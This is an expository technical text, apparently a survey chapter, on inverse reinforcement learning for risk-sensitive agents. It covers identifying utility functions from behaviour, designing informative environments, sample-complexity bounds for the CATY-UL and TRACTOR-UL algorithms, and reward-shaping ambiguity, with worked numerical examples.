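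Lazzati and Metelli also prove that if two utilities differ by at most δ at every return a task can produce, their expected utilities for any policy differ by at most δ, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. A designer who plans with one utility therefore loses at most 2δ in expected utility under the other, with at most δ from overrating the chosen policy and at most δ from underrating the best one. So narrow bounds on U keep imitation and evaluation accurate in every task with the same number of steps. Predictions can still be wrong when two actions are nearly equal in value, but such errors make little difference to expected utility.

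Ambiguity about rewards can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose preferences may change over time. For example, a hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 1 and the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising one step later and 30 for the benefit one step after that. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it may not exercise. Skalse and Abate find that the behaviour of such agents generally provides too little information about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

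### Combining several environments

An observer can learn more by watching the same agent in several environments with different transition probabilities and rewards. A utility must then make the policy observed in each environment optimal there, so the feasible utility set is the intersection of the sets for each environment. In the linear programme, each environment adds inequalities on the same U.

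If the observer in the first prediction example also sees the agent choose a₁ in the new task, the sum U(0.25) + U(0.75) must lie between 0.2 × U(1) and U(1), which excludes the nearly flat utility. If the agent chooses a₂ instead, the sum is at most 0.2 × U(1), which excludes the other utility.

A new environment does not narrow the set of possible utility functions if it involves no chance, or if every remaining function would lead to the same choices in it. The method also assumes that the agent has the same utility function in every environment. If someone is cautious with savings and adventurous at a casino, there may be no single function that fits both settings, even though a different one fits each.

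### Standard gambles inside a decision process

Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing the agent in enough environments determines U exactly. Their result holds for any number of states, actions and steps, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. It assumes that the observer sees all of the agent's deterministic optimal policies for every possible combination of initial state, transition probabilities and rewards.

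The proof builds standard gambles into a decision process. At the first step, a₁ leads to a sure return, while a₂ leads to a higher return with probability q and a lower one otherwise. Later actions don't affect the return. At the value of q where the agent switches from a₁ to a₂, it shows both the policy that starts with a₁ and the one that starts with a₂.

The proof begins with three gambles whose outcomes are closer together than 0 and the maximum return H, because the observer cannot offer a gamble between those two extremes. A reward depends only on the state, the action and the step, so a₂ gives the same first-step reward whichever outcome follows. A return of H requires a reward of 1 at every step, so if a₂ can lead to H, its bad outcome must be at least 1.

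Take H = 2 and an agent with U(G) = G²/2, whose utility the observer does not know. The agent is indifferent at these probabilities:

| Sure return | Higher return | Lower return | q at indifference | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 5/12 | U(1.5) = 5/6 + (7/12)U(1) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3/8 | U(1) = (3/8)U(1.5) + (5/8)U(0.5) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | U(0.5) = (1/4)U(1) |

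Substituting the top and bottom equations into the middle one gives

U(1) = 5/16 + (7/32)U(1) + (5/32)U(1) = 5/16 + (3/8)U(1),

so U(1) = 0.5. The other equations then give U(0.5) = 0.125 and U(1.5) = 1.125, which are the true values.

The method works for any admissible utility. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the indifference probabilities from top to bottom, then

U(1) = H · q₁q₂ / (1 − q₂(1 − q₁) − (1 − q₂)q₃).

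Both 1 − q₁ and q₃ are below 1, so the two subtracted terms add up to less than 1 and the denominator is always positive.

Once the observer knows U(1), they can find the utility of any other return from just one more indifference probability. The gamble is between 1 and 0 for returns below 1, and between H and 1 for returns above 1. The agent in the example is indifferent between a sure 0.7 and a 49% chance of 1, so U(0.7) = 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245.

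The agent does not need to display its ties, because an observer who sees its choice at every q can find the switching point without them. Rational values of q are enough, since they come arbitrarily close to the switching point from both sides. Because U is continuous, the observer also needs to test only rational returns. This reduces "every environment" to an infinite list, which is still more than any experiment can run. With a finite number of environments, the observer gets only bounds on U.

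### Choosing informative environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an observer should choose environments to infer a risk-neutral agent's reward for each state. No experiment can determine the reward's scale and zero point, which are as arbitrary as those of a utility. Further experiments can remove the rest of the ambiguity, unless the reward is constant.

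If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, two rounds of binary search are enough. In the first round, the agent starts in one of two states and can stay there or move to the other, so its choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can contain many such pairs, so a knockout tournament finds the best and worst of d states in about log₂ d environments each. In the second round, each remaining state offers a choice between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. In each new environment, the observer adjusts all these gambles at once and halves the interval of possible utilities for every remaining state.

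The total number of environments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a reward scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.001, about 24 environments are enough. The gambles are standard gambles with states as prizes, so the same kind of search is suited to finding utilities, but the theorem covers only rewards.

Most observers cannot choose environments so freely. When the choice is restricted to a list, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that selects the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of reward functions still compatible with the behaviour, whatever the agent does. The observer can use any prior probability distribution in place of volume.

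They prove that the rule needs at most n · ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the largest reduction in volume that any strategy can guarantee with n environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume. With V = 1 and ε = 0.01, about 23 greedy choices are enough to come within 0.01 of the best guarantee for five environments. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have earlier.

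Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated 10 × 10 mazes, in which the observer could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The table gives the largest error for any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the observer chose the mazes | Largest error in the estimated rewards |
|---|---|
| One maze, best result from many tried | above 5 |
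| 25 mazes, better of two random methods | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy rule | 0.27 |

The random methods seemed to stop improving eventually, perhaps because they kept producing mazes that gave the same information. The greedy results are approximate because the program compared ten sampled mazes in each round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. A later paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses multiple tasks and aims to generalise to new ones, whereas most earlier methods were designed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments they were given.

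#### The greedy rule applied to a utility

The greedy rule also works for utilities, since the feasible utility set is convex and the observer can measure its volume on a grid of returns. In the earlier two-step example, one choice left a triangle of feasible pairs (U(1), U(1.5)) with corners (0, 0), (0, 2/3) and (2, 2). The observer can next offer the agent a sure return of 1.5 or a gamble that returns 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The agent prefers the gamble if U(1.5) is below 2q + (1 − q)U(1). That boundary is a line through the corner (2, 2), and with q = 1/6 it cuts the triangle in half, so either choice removes half the area.

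Repeating this with new values of q halves the area each time but never determines the utility, because all the boundaries pass through the same corner. The remaining triangle shrinks towards a line on which U(1) can still be anything between 0 and 2, so a small area does not guarantee accurate predictions. To determine the utility, the observer has to vary the returns as well as q, as in the proof with three gambles. An observer who cares about a particular new choice would do better to pick environments that narrow the range of possible predictions for that choice.

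#### Interactive questioning about risk

Work on active questioning of risk-sensitive agents mostly uses other models of risk. Chen and colleagues (2019) let the learner ask for additional demonstrations. This made an earlier method more efficient, according to *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023). Lazzati and Metelli note that this line of work uses a kind of environment that is less expressive than an MDP and where every action at a given stage faces the same random event.

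Cheng and colleagues study an agent that minimises a risk measure of its costs. In their simulations, the measure mixes the average cost with the average of the worst outcomes. The learner has a finite list of candidates, each with its own cost function and risk measure, and assumes one of them describes the agent. In each round, the learner designs an environment and the agent responds with its best action.

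They prove that for any two different candidates, some environment makes the agent's best action depend on which of them is true. The proof requires at least three different costs. With only two, every candidate simply prefers the action with the smaller chance of the higher cost. (The same is true of utilities: if a task has only two possible returns, all increasing utilities agree.)

The learner gives each candidate a weight proportional to e^(−kR), where k sets how quickly the weight falls as R grows. R is the candidate's total regret, the extra risk that the agent's actions would have caused if that candidate were true, and it is the counterpart of non-compatibility. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learner draws environments at random, the weight of the true candidate approaches 1 with probability 1, but they give no rate of convergence.

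They also propose two rules for choosing the next environment. Both select environments where acting on either of two candidates would lose a lot by the standard of the other. One rule compares only the two highest-weighted candidates, and the other averages over pairs drawn according to the weights.

In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 available environments, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to converge, while both design rules converged much faster. In a version with an endless task and an unknown discount factor, learning was slower and the averaging rule gave more consistent results. A larger k speeds up learning but can make the learner confident in the wrong candidate.

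Another simulation used a true risk level of 0.24, which fell between two of the 21 listed levels. The method eventually selected a neighbouring level with the designed questions but reached no decision with random ones. Cheng and colleagues intend the method for automated financial advice, where a client will not answer hundreds of questions. Their agents were artificial and always chose optimally, so the results do not show how well the method would work with real clients.

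### How few environments are enough

How many environments the observer needs depends heavily on what it assumes about U. If U is on a known finite list, one environment may be enough. Cheng and colleagues prove this for risk measures when the learner knows the costs and can offer as many actions as there are candidates. One environment can also be enough for utilities. Suppose the agent's utility is proportional to √G, G or G², and it chooses among three actions. The table gives expected utilities in units of U(1).

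| Action | √G | G | G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | **0.707** | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.21, otherwise 0 | 0.634 | **0.510** | 0.360 |
| 1 with probability 0.375, otherwise 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | **0.375** |

Each utility on the list has a different best action, so one choice identifies the agent's utility. But most of that certainty comes from assuming that the agent's utility is on the list. Without that assumption, a choice of the sure 0.5 shows only that U(0.5) is at least 0.525 × U(1).

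If U can be any continuous, strictly increasing function, no fixed number of finite environments can determine it to a given accuracy. Finitely many environments test only finitely many returns, and almost all of U's increase may occur between two consecutive tested returns. Limiting U's slope rules out such a steep increase.

Lazzati and Metelli do not say how many environments an observer would then need. Amin and Singh's logarithmic count applies to rewards and depends on asking about every state at once. A task with three or more steps could similarly cover many gambles at once by sending the agent at random to one of many counters, each with its own gamble, but Lazzati and Metelli prove no corresponding bound for utilities. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether one environment can always separate a whole group of candidates from the rest.

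The number of environments also may not show how little an agent gains by its choices. Suppose one agent has U(0.5) = 0.99, U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.01, and another has 0.495, 0.5 and 0.515. In the three gambles of the proof, both agents have q₁ = 0.01 and q₃ = 0.99, but q₂ is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. If the observer offers the middle gamble with q = 3/8, the agents choose differently, but each gains only 0.0025 by its choice. If the agent were careless about such small amounts, the observer couldn't tell from these gambles whether U(1) is 1 or 0.5.

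## Estimating compatible utilities from recorded behaviour

Small differences in expected utility also cause problems when the agent never makes a mistake but the observer has limited data. So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy and the transition probabilities exactly, but a real observer has to estimate both.

Lazzati and Metelli give their observer two sources of data. The first is a fixed set of trajectories recorded in N environments. Each trajectory lists the states and actions of one whole run. The second is a simulator of each environment, which the observer can use to draw a next state for any state, action and step, as often as they like. The observer knows the rewards, every environment has H steps, and the agent has the same utility function in all of them. Someone studying players of a computer game might be in this position, with a limited archive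 of human games but unlimited use of the game's software.

### Why the observer needs a tolerance

In symbols, the non-compatibility of a utility U is

C(U) = J*(U) − J_E(U).

Here J*(U) is the highest expected utility any policy can reach, and J_E(U) is the expected utility the observed policy reaches. The observer has to estimate both.

In the earlier two-step task, the agent chooses a₁ over a₂. Suppose that in 100 recorded trajectories the return is 1 in 43 cases, 1.5 in 48 and 2 in 9. The observer also draws 100 next states for each action from the simulator. In these samples, a₁ returns 1 in 41 cases, 1.5 in 49 and 2 in 10, while a₂ returns 1 in 22 cases and 1.5 in 78. For the linear utility, the recorded returns average 1.33. The best action seems to be a₂, with an average of 1.39 in the samples, so the estimate of C(U) is 0.06. The table shows the same calculation for three other utilities.

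| Utility function | True C(U) | Estimated C(U) |
|---|---|---|
| √(2G) | 0.0368 | 0.0426 |
| G | 0.0500 | 0.0600 |
| G³/4 | 0.0031 | 0.0234 |
| G⁴/8 | 0 | 0.0238 |

Only G⁴/8 fits the agent's choice, yet its estimated loss is slightly worse than that of G³/4, which does not fit. All of the apparent loss for G⁴/8 comes from a mismatch between two samples of the same action, a₁, which did slightly better in the simulator than in the recordings. More data would reduce this mismatch, but however small the sampling error, some utilities miss the feasible set by even less.

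Lazzati and Metelli therefore replace the feasible set with a larger one, which contains every utility whose total non-compatibility over the N environments is at most a tolerance Δ:

C₁(U) + … + C_N(U) ≤ Δ.

No term is negative, so a good fit in one environment cannot make up for a bad one in another. With Δ = 0, the condition describes the exact feasible set. With Δ > 0, the set is larger but still convex, because J*(U) is a maximum of functions that are linear in U and J_E(U) is linear.

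Like the upper limit on losses in the linear programme, the tolerance can also allow for an agent that makes mistakes.

A small tolerance can admit many more utilities. In the two-step task, Δ = 0.03 is 1.5% of the utility scale, but it enlarges the area of compatible pairs (U(1), U(1.5)) from 0.667 to about 0.859. It also admits some concave utilities, although none fits exactly. With U(1) = 1.85 and U(1.5) = 1.95, for example, the possible returns differ so little in utility that choosing the wrong action lowers the agent's expected utility by only 0.015. Every concave utility within this tolerance has U(1) of at least 1.4, so a slope limit below 1.4 would exclude them all.

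### Testing a given utility

Lazzati and Metelli's CATY-UL algorithm (for "compatibility for utility learning") decides whether a given utility is within the tolerance. It first draws the same number of next states for every combination of state, action and step, and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. The observer does this once and can reuse the estimates for every candidate utility.

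For each candidate U, the algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It adds up the rewards along each recorded trajectory, moves the returns onto the grid and averages U over them. This estimates J_E(U).
2. It plans backwards through the enlarged states, using the estimated transition probabilities and the rounded rewards. This estimates J*(U).
3. It subtracts the first number from the second in each environment and adds up the differences.
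4. It accepts U if the total is at most Δ.

In the first step, the observer only needs to know how good the results were and doesn't have to learn the agent's policy. Learning the policy would be hard, since it may depend on the whole history and most histories never appear in the recordings.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, the estimated total is within ε of the true total with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, CATY-UL accepts every utility whose true total is at most Δ − ε and rejects every utility whose true total is above Δ + ε. It may accept or reject utilities between these bounds. An observer who sets Δ = 0 therefore has no guarantee that the agent's own utility will pass, and in the example above G⁴/8 would fail. Setting Δ = ε guarantees, with the same probability, that the agent's utility passes and that every utility whose true total is above 2ε fails.

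The table gives how much data is enough in each environment, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and L is an upper bound on the slope of U.

| | One utility, fixed in advance | Any number of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | N²H²/ε² | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ |
| Samples from the simulator | N²SAH⁴/ε² | N²SAH⁵(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |

To test one utility, the observer needs a number of trajectories that grows with the square of H/ε, where H is the length of the utility scale and ε is the permitted error. The number of trajectories does not depend on the number of states or actions, but the number of simulator samples grows in proportion to each. Halving ε quadruples both the trajectories and the samples needed.

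For many utilities, halving ε multiplies the number of trajectories by 16, and the number of simulator samples grows with the square of the number of states. With N = 1, H = 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.5, the expression for the number of trajectories equals 100 for one utility and 1,000,000 for many.

The first column contains N² because the errors from N environments can add up, so the proof keeps each error below a share of ε/N. If ε grows in proportion to N, keeping the allowed average error per environment constant, the number of trajectories needed from each environment hardly changes.

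### Do many utilities need more trajectories?

For one utility, the number of trajectories follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The average utility of τ independent trajectories differs from its expected value by more than zH with probability at most

2e^(−2τz²).

Take H = 5 and ε = 0.5 again, with δ = 0.05. The proof allows a third of ε and half of δ for this error, so z is 1/30 and the probability must be at most 0.025. This requires 1,972 trajectories.

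The inequality applies only to a utility that the observer chose before seeing the data. If they look at the data first, they may pick the utility whose average is furthest from its true value. To test 1,000 utilities from a list fixed in advance, the observer can divide the permitted probability of failure by 1,000. That takes about 5,080 trajectories, only 2.6 times as many as for one utility, because the number grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

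Lazzati and Metelli extend this to infinitely many utilities with a covering argument. On the grid, a utility is a vector of d numbers between 0 and H. They choose a finite list of vectors such that every possible vector is close to one on the list. The logarithm of the list's length grows roughly in proportion to d, and so does the number of trajectories needed. Their proof uses a grid width proportional to ε², which makes d proportional to 1/ε². A single utility already requires a number of trajectories that scales as 1/ε², so the number needed for all utilities scales roughly as 1/ε⁴.

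This proves that 1/ε⁴ trajectories are enough, but not that they are necessary. Nearly all the vectors on the list rise and fall repeatedly, which no increasing utility does. A different argument, which Lazzati and Metelli do not use, gives a much smaller number.

Expected utility is the sum of the steps in U, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it, as in the test for choices between lotteries. Here the steps add up to H, so if the recordings give the probability of a return of at least x to within z for every x simultaneously, they also give the expected utility to within zH for every increasing utility simultaneously.

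The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that the probability that any of these estimates is off by more than z is again at most 2e^(−2τz²). So the same 1,972 trajectories are enough for all increasing utilities together, including any the observer picks after looking at the data. Bounding this part of the error requires no slope limit.

The number of trajectories needed cannot in general grow more slowly than 1/ε². Suppose two actions are equally good under the agent's own utility, so it chooses between them at random, but their values differ by H/2 under a candidate utility. To estimate the candidate's non-compatibility to within ε, the observer has to estimate how often the agent takes the worse action to within 2ε/H. If the agent takes each action about half the time, this requires on the order of H²/ε² trajectories, similar to the number of flips needed to detect a bias of 2ε/H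 in a coin.

For a single utility, the observer needs enough simulator samples to accurately estimate the average of one set of values over the next states. To cover all utilities, Lazzati and Metelli's proof uses enough samples to accurately estimate the whole distribution over next states. That distribution has S − 1 free probabilities, which is why the number of samples has an extra factor of S.

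In a task with very many states, the observer can do better by applying the single-utility result to a finite list of utilities that closely approximates every increasing utility with slope at most L. The logarithm of the list's length grows as NHL/ε, and this term replaces the extra S.

### The size of the grid

The theorem sets the grid width at

ε₀ = ε²/(72HL²N²).

With N = 1, H = 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.25/36,000, or about 0.000007, and the grid has about 720,000 points. A five-step task with only ten states would have about 14.4 million enlarged states, and the algorithm must plan over all of them again for each candidate.

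The grid is this fine because the bound on the projection error, L√(2Hε₀), is weak. The proof allows a third of ε, about 0.167, for all the errors the grid causes. The bound on the projection error takes up 0.083 of that, although the true error is at most Lε₀/4, or about 0.00002. Rounding the rewards accounts for less than 0.0004.

With the tighter bound, the observer can get the same guarantee by choosing ε₀ so that Lε₀/4 + HLε₀ equals 0.167. The width is then 1/315, the grid has 1,576 points and the ten-state task has about 31,500 enlarged states.

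### Finding a compatible utility

An observer without a candidate can use the second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL (from "extractor"), which searches for a utility with low total non-compatibility. It starts from any increasing utility U₀ on the grid and repeats four steps. In each environment, it

1. plans the best policy for the current utility U_t with the estimated transition probabilities;
2. simulates K runs of that policy and records the distribution of returns, η_t;
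3. subtracts the agent's estimated return distribution, η_E, and adds up the differences over the environments to get g_t;
4. moves the utility to U_t − αg_t, where α is the step size, and replaces the result with the nearest function that satisfies all the constraints on U.

Each iteration lowers the utility of returns that the planned policy reaches more often than the agent does, and raises the utility of returns that the agent reaches more often. The output is the average of the utilities from all iterations.

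Suppose the search in the two-step task starts from the linear utility, with exact probabilities and a grid width of 0.5. The best action is then a₂, and the difference in probabilities is −0.2 at a return of 1, +0.3 at 1.5 and −0.1 at 2. A step of size α = 0.5 changes U(1) from 1 to 1.1, U(1.5) from 1.5 to 1.35 and U(2) from 2 to 2.05. The projection sets U(2) back to 2. Now a₁ has an expected utility of 1.315 and a₂ has 1.3, so the new utility fits. At the next iteration, the planned policy takes a₁, the two return distributions agree and the utility stops changing.

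With α = 3, the first step would have given U(1) = 1.6 and U(1.5) = 0.6, which is not increasing. With a slope limit of 2, the nearest function that satisfies the constraints has both values equal to 1.1. The algorithm allows flat stretches like this because there is no nearest strictly increasing function, as another one is always closer.

#### Why the difference points the right way

Let f(U) be the total non-compatibility of U, and let g be the difference between the return distribution of the best policy for U and that of the agent, summed over the environments. Then for any other utility V,

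f(V) ≥ f(U) + Σ_G g(G) · [V(G) − U(G)].

The policy that is best for U may not be best for V, so the highest expected utility under V is at least what this policy achieves under V. The agent's expected utility is linear in the utility function and changes by exactly the amount in the formula when V replaces U. Subtracting the agent's expected utility from the highest expected utility gives the inequality.

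A vector g with this property is called a subgradient. It is the ordinary gradient of f where only one return distribution is best. f has no gradient where two policies with different distributions tie, but either policy gives a valid subgradient.

Now let V be the agent's true utility, so that f(V) = 0. The inequality becomes

Σ_G g(G) · [U(G) − V(G)] ≥ f(U).

A step of size α against g therefore changes the squared distance between U and V by at most −2αf(U) + α²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If f(U) is large compared with α, the step brings U closer to V. The projection cannot increase the distance to V, because V is in the convex set onto which it projects.

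The same holds for every other compatible utility V, so the search approaches all of them at once, without moving toward the agent's true utility in particular. A single step may also overshoot. Averaging protects against this because f is convex, so its value at the average is at most the average of its values.

#### The guarantee

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output's total non-compatibility is at most ε. They assume that the agent's own utility has slope at most L and that the projection is exact, though they expect approximate projections to work in practice. Their theorem requires as much data as testing many utilities does, because each U_t depends on the data and the observer could not have fixed it in advance.

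The number of iterations must be on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. For the example with H = 5, the constants in the proof give about 8 billion iterations with a step size of 0.025, on a grid of 800,000 points. The tighter projection bound reduces this to about 40 million iterations on a grid of about 4,000 points. That is still a lot of planning.

An observer can also minimise the same total with the linear programme for the feasible set. They use the estimated probabilities, drop the condition that V₁(s₀, 0) be at most the agent's expected utility, and instead minimise the difference between the two, summed over the environments. This takes one large computation instead of millions of small ones.

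The output can have low non-compatibility without resembling the agent's utility. In the two-step task with L = 2, for example, the search may end at the function that is flat from a return of 1 onwards, which fits either choice. The observer can rule out such functions by requiring a small minimum slope, as long as the agent's utility is at least that steep.

### How the results for rewards compare

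Researchers know more about how much data is needed to infer rewards than to infer utilities. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved that when the observer can sample any state and action, every algorithm for estimating the feasible reward set needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples in the worst case, so the S² factor is unavoidable. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors.

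Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a lower bound of the same form for classifying rewards by their non-compatibility. In their setting, the observer explores by acting in the environment from the start, and the bound counts whole runs. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

A run contains H transitions, so CATY-IRL uses on the order of H⁴ transitions, while the theorem for utilities gives a bound on the order of H⁵ samples, even though the observer estimating utilities has a more convenient simulator. Lazzati and Metelli prove only that these amounts of data are sufficient, so the extra factor of H may come from the proof rather than the problem itself.

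#### Large state spaces

To estimate the feasible reward set, the observer has to know which action the agent takes in each state. Lazzati and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states, S, even if the agent is deterministic and the observer can ask what it would do in any state. This remains true in the linear MDPs described earlier, which have d known features.

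Testing a reward requires only an estimate of the agent's expected return. In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² runs to explore the environment, regardless of the number of states. With a million states and d = 50 features, the factor d² is 2,500, whereas treating every state separately gives a factor of S² = 10¹².

Lazzati and Metelli leave inferring utilities in high-dimensional problems to future work. These problems are hard because they require exploring the environment and planning over S states for every possible total reward. The number of recorded trajectories needed does not depend on S.

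Linear structure might help here too. In a linear MDP, the expected value of the next state is linear in the features, and this remains true for each fixed total of rewards. So the values at each step would need only one weight per feature for each total on the grid. With 50 features and 1,576 totals, that is about 79,000 weights per step. Someone would still have to prove how much data it takes to learn them.

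#### Recordings without a simulator

Both algorithms for utilities need samples of actions that the agent avoids, and recordings may not contain any. For rewards in tasks with finitely many states, Lazzati and colleagues address this in *Reward Compatibility* with an algorithm called CATY-OFF-IRL. The data it needs grows as H⁴(S + log(1/δ)) · log(1/δ)/(ε²d_min), where d_min reflects how well the recordings cover the environment. If the rarest relevant state-action pair appears in one run out of 1,000, the observer needs about 1,000 times as many runs as with d_min = 1. They leave the offline problem for linear MDPs open.

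Earlier work on offline rewards used two sets, one inside the feasible set and one containing it. The same idea works for utilities. Suppose the observer of the two-step task knows the probabilities for a₁ but has never seen a₂ taken. The observer also knows that a₂ gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and that the second reward is 0, 0.5 or 1.

For a utility to be certain to fit, a₁ must be at least as good as the best that a₂ could offer, which is a sure return of 1.5. This requires

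U(1.5) ≤ 0.4 + 0.8U(1).

A utility is possibly compatible if it ranks a₁ above the worst result a₂ could have, a sure 0.5, and every increasing utility does. In the plane of U(1) and U(1.5), the certain set has an area of 0.4 and the possible set has an area of 2. The true feasible set lies between them, with an area of 0.667. Even a rough estimate of what a₂ leads to would narrow the gap between the certain and possible sets, while more recordings of a₁ would not.

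## When the reward function is unknown too

Every method so far starts by adding up known rewards to find the return of a run. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't do this, so they can't tell whether two histories left the agent equally well off. A cautious choice could then mean that the agent dislikes risk, or that it wants the prize less than the observer supposed. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* points out that methods which assume expected utility can conflate what people value with how they weigh uncertainty.

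### A coffee or a lunch

Suppose an agent gets a free lunch, a coffee or nothing on each of H days. Let the reward be 0 for nothing and 1 for lunch, which only fixes the zero and the unit. The reward for a coffee is an unknown number x between them. With H = 1, the observer runs a standard gamble and finds that the agent is indifferent between a certain coffee and a 60% chance of lunch. This means that U(x) = 0.6 × U(1), which many pairs of x and U satisfy:

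| Reward for a coffee | Utility function | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | √G | Averse |
| 0.60 | G | Neutral |
| 0.775 | G² | Seeking |

More gambles of this kind don't help, because x affects the agent's choices only through U(x). In general, the observer can replace every reward r with φ(r), where φ is any continuous, strictly increasing function, and replace U with a function that undoes φ and then applies U. Every outcome keeps its utility, so the agent's choices don't change.

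Suppose the agent must choose, with no chance involved, between coffee on both days and lunch on one day with nothing on the other. If it takes the lunch, 2x is at most 1, which rules out the last two rows of the table. The agent must then also be risk-averse somewhere, because it prefers a guaranteed coffee, with a reward of at most 0.5, to a 55% chance of lunch, which has an average reward of 0.55.

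Longer tasks narrow the range further. If x is really 0.36, choices without chance give these limits:

| Days | Comparison that sets the newest limit | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 coffees or 1 lunch | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 coffees or 1 lunch | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 coffees or 2 lunches | 0.333 to 0.4 |
| 10 | 8 coffees or 3 lunches | 0.333 to 0.375 |

No ten-day task can narrow the last range, even if it involves chance, because every x strictly inside it puts all the possible ten-day totals in the same order. An observer who picks the wrong x can therefore assign each value of U to the corresponding new total, and that x and the adjusted U will together predict the same choice in every ten-day task. Only a longer task or a new kind of outcome could narrow the range further.

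If rewards can take every value in an interval, two steps are enough to remove almost all of this freedom. A relabelling φ then works only if φ(x) + φ(y) depends on nothing but x + y, so that

φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y) + φ(0).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this have the form φ(x) = cx + d with c positive, so φ changes only the unit and the zero of the reward.

All of this assumes that rewards add up. An agent that tires of coffee might choose one lunch over two coffees even if it values the first coffee at 0.6. The observer would then underestimate x and therefore overestimate the agent's caution, even though the choice involved no risk.

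### When every utility fits

The observer in the coffee example can design new tasks, but one who sees only a single fixed task with unknown rewards may learn nothing about U. As with risk-neutral agents, any deterministic Markovian policy can be explained by a reward of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for any other. Following the policy then guarantees the highest possible return, H, so it is optimal under every increasing utility.

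An agent that always plays safe in the wallet example could therefore have any utility function. But if an agent plays safe with an empty wallet and gambles with a full one, and strictly prefers each choice, the observer can rule out linear and exponential utility functions without knowing any of the rewards.

The observer can't tell whether the agent becomes bolder or more cautious as it gets richer. The state that seemed to give no reward may be the valuable one, in which case the agent gambles when poor and plays safe when rich. A utility that is convex at low returns and concave at high ones would then produce the same choices. If the task had a separate counter for each wallet, the policy would be Markovian and every utility would fit again.

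### Shaping a reward

Ordinary IRL has a different ambiguity. Give each state s at each step h a number ψ_h(s), called a potential, with ψ = 0 after the last step. Potential shaping changes the reward to

r_h(s, a) + ψ_h(s) − Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) · ψ_{h+1}(s′).

Each potential is added once and, on average, subtracted once. Over a whole run, everything cancels except ψ₁(s₀), the potential of the initial state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. A risk-neutral agent's best policy therefore stays the same. The numbers W in the earlier formula for feasible rewards are potentials of this kind.

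*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity for agents that maximise expected return plus a bonus for randomising. These agents take better actions more often, so an observer can infer from the action frequencies how much better those actions are. In a fixed environment, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes at state-action pairs the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding result for endless tasks with discounting, and stresses that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

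For a risk-sensitive agent, shaping can change the best policy. For example, suppose a two-step task has a safe action, which pays 0.45 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and a risky action, which leads to a good or a bad state with even odds. The good state pays 1 at the second step and the bad state pays 0. If the good state has a potential of −1 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping removes the payment of 1 and adds its expected value, 0.5, to the reward for choosing the risky action. The risky action then pays a certain 0.5 at the first step instead of 1 or 0 with even odds at the second.

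| Utility function | Risky action, original reward | Risky action, shaped reward | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| √(2G) | 0.707 | 1 | 0.949 |
| G²/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.101 |

The risk-neutral agent treats the two rewards alike and takes the risky action under both. The agent with the concave utility takes the safe action under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, it takes the "risky" action, which no longer carries any risk. The agent with the convex utility happens to choose the same action under both rewards. But if the safe action yielded 0.6, with a utility of 0.18, this agent would take the risky action under the original reward and the safe one under the shaped reward.

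The change in timing doesn't affect the agent's behavior, since the agent applies U only to the total. Shaping can affect behavior because it replaces a random reward with its average. If all the states that can follow an action have the same potential, shaping only changes the timing of rewards that were already certain. Every run's return then changes by the same amount, ψ₁(s₀), and if that is zero, no agent of this kind behaves differently.

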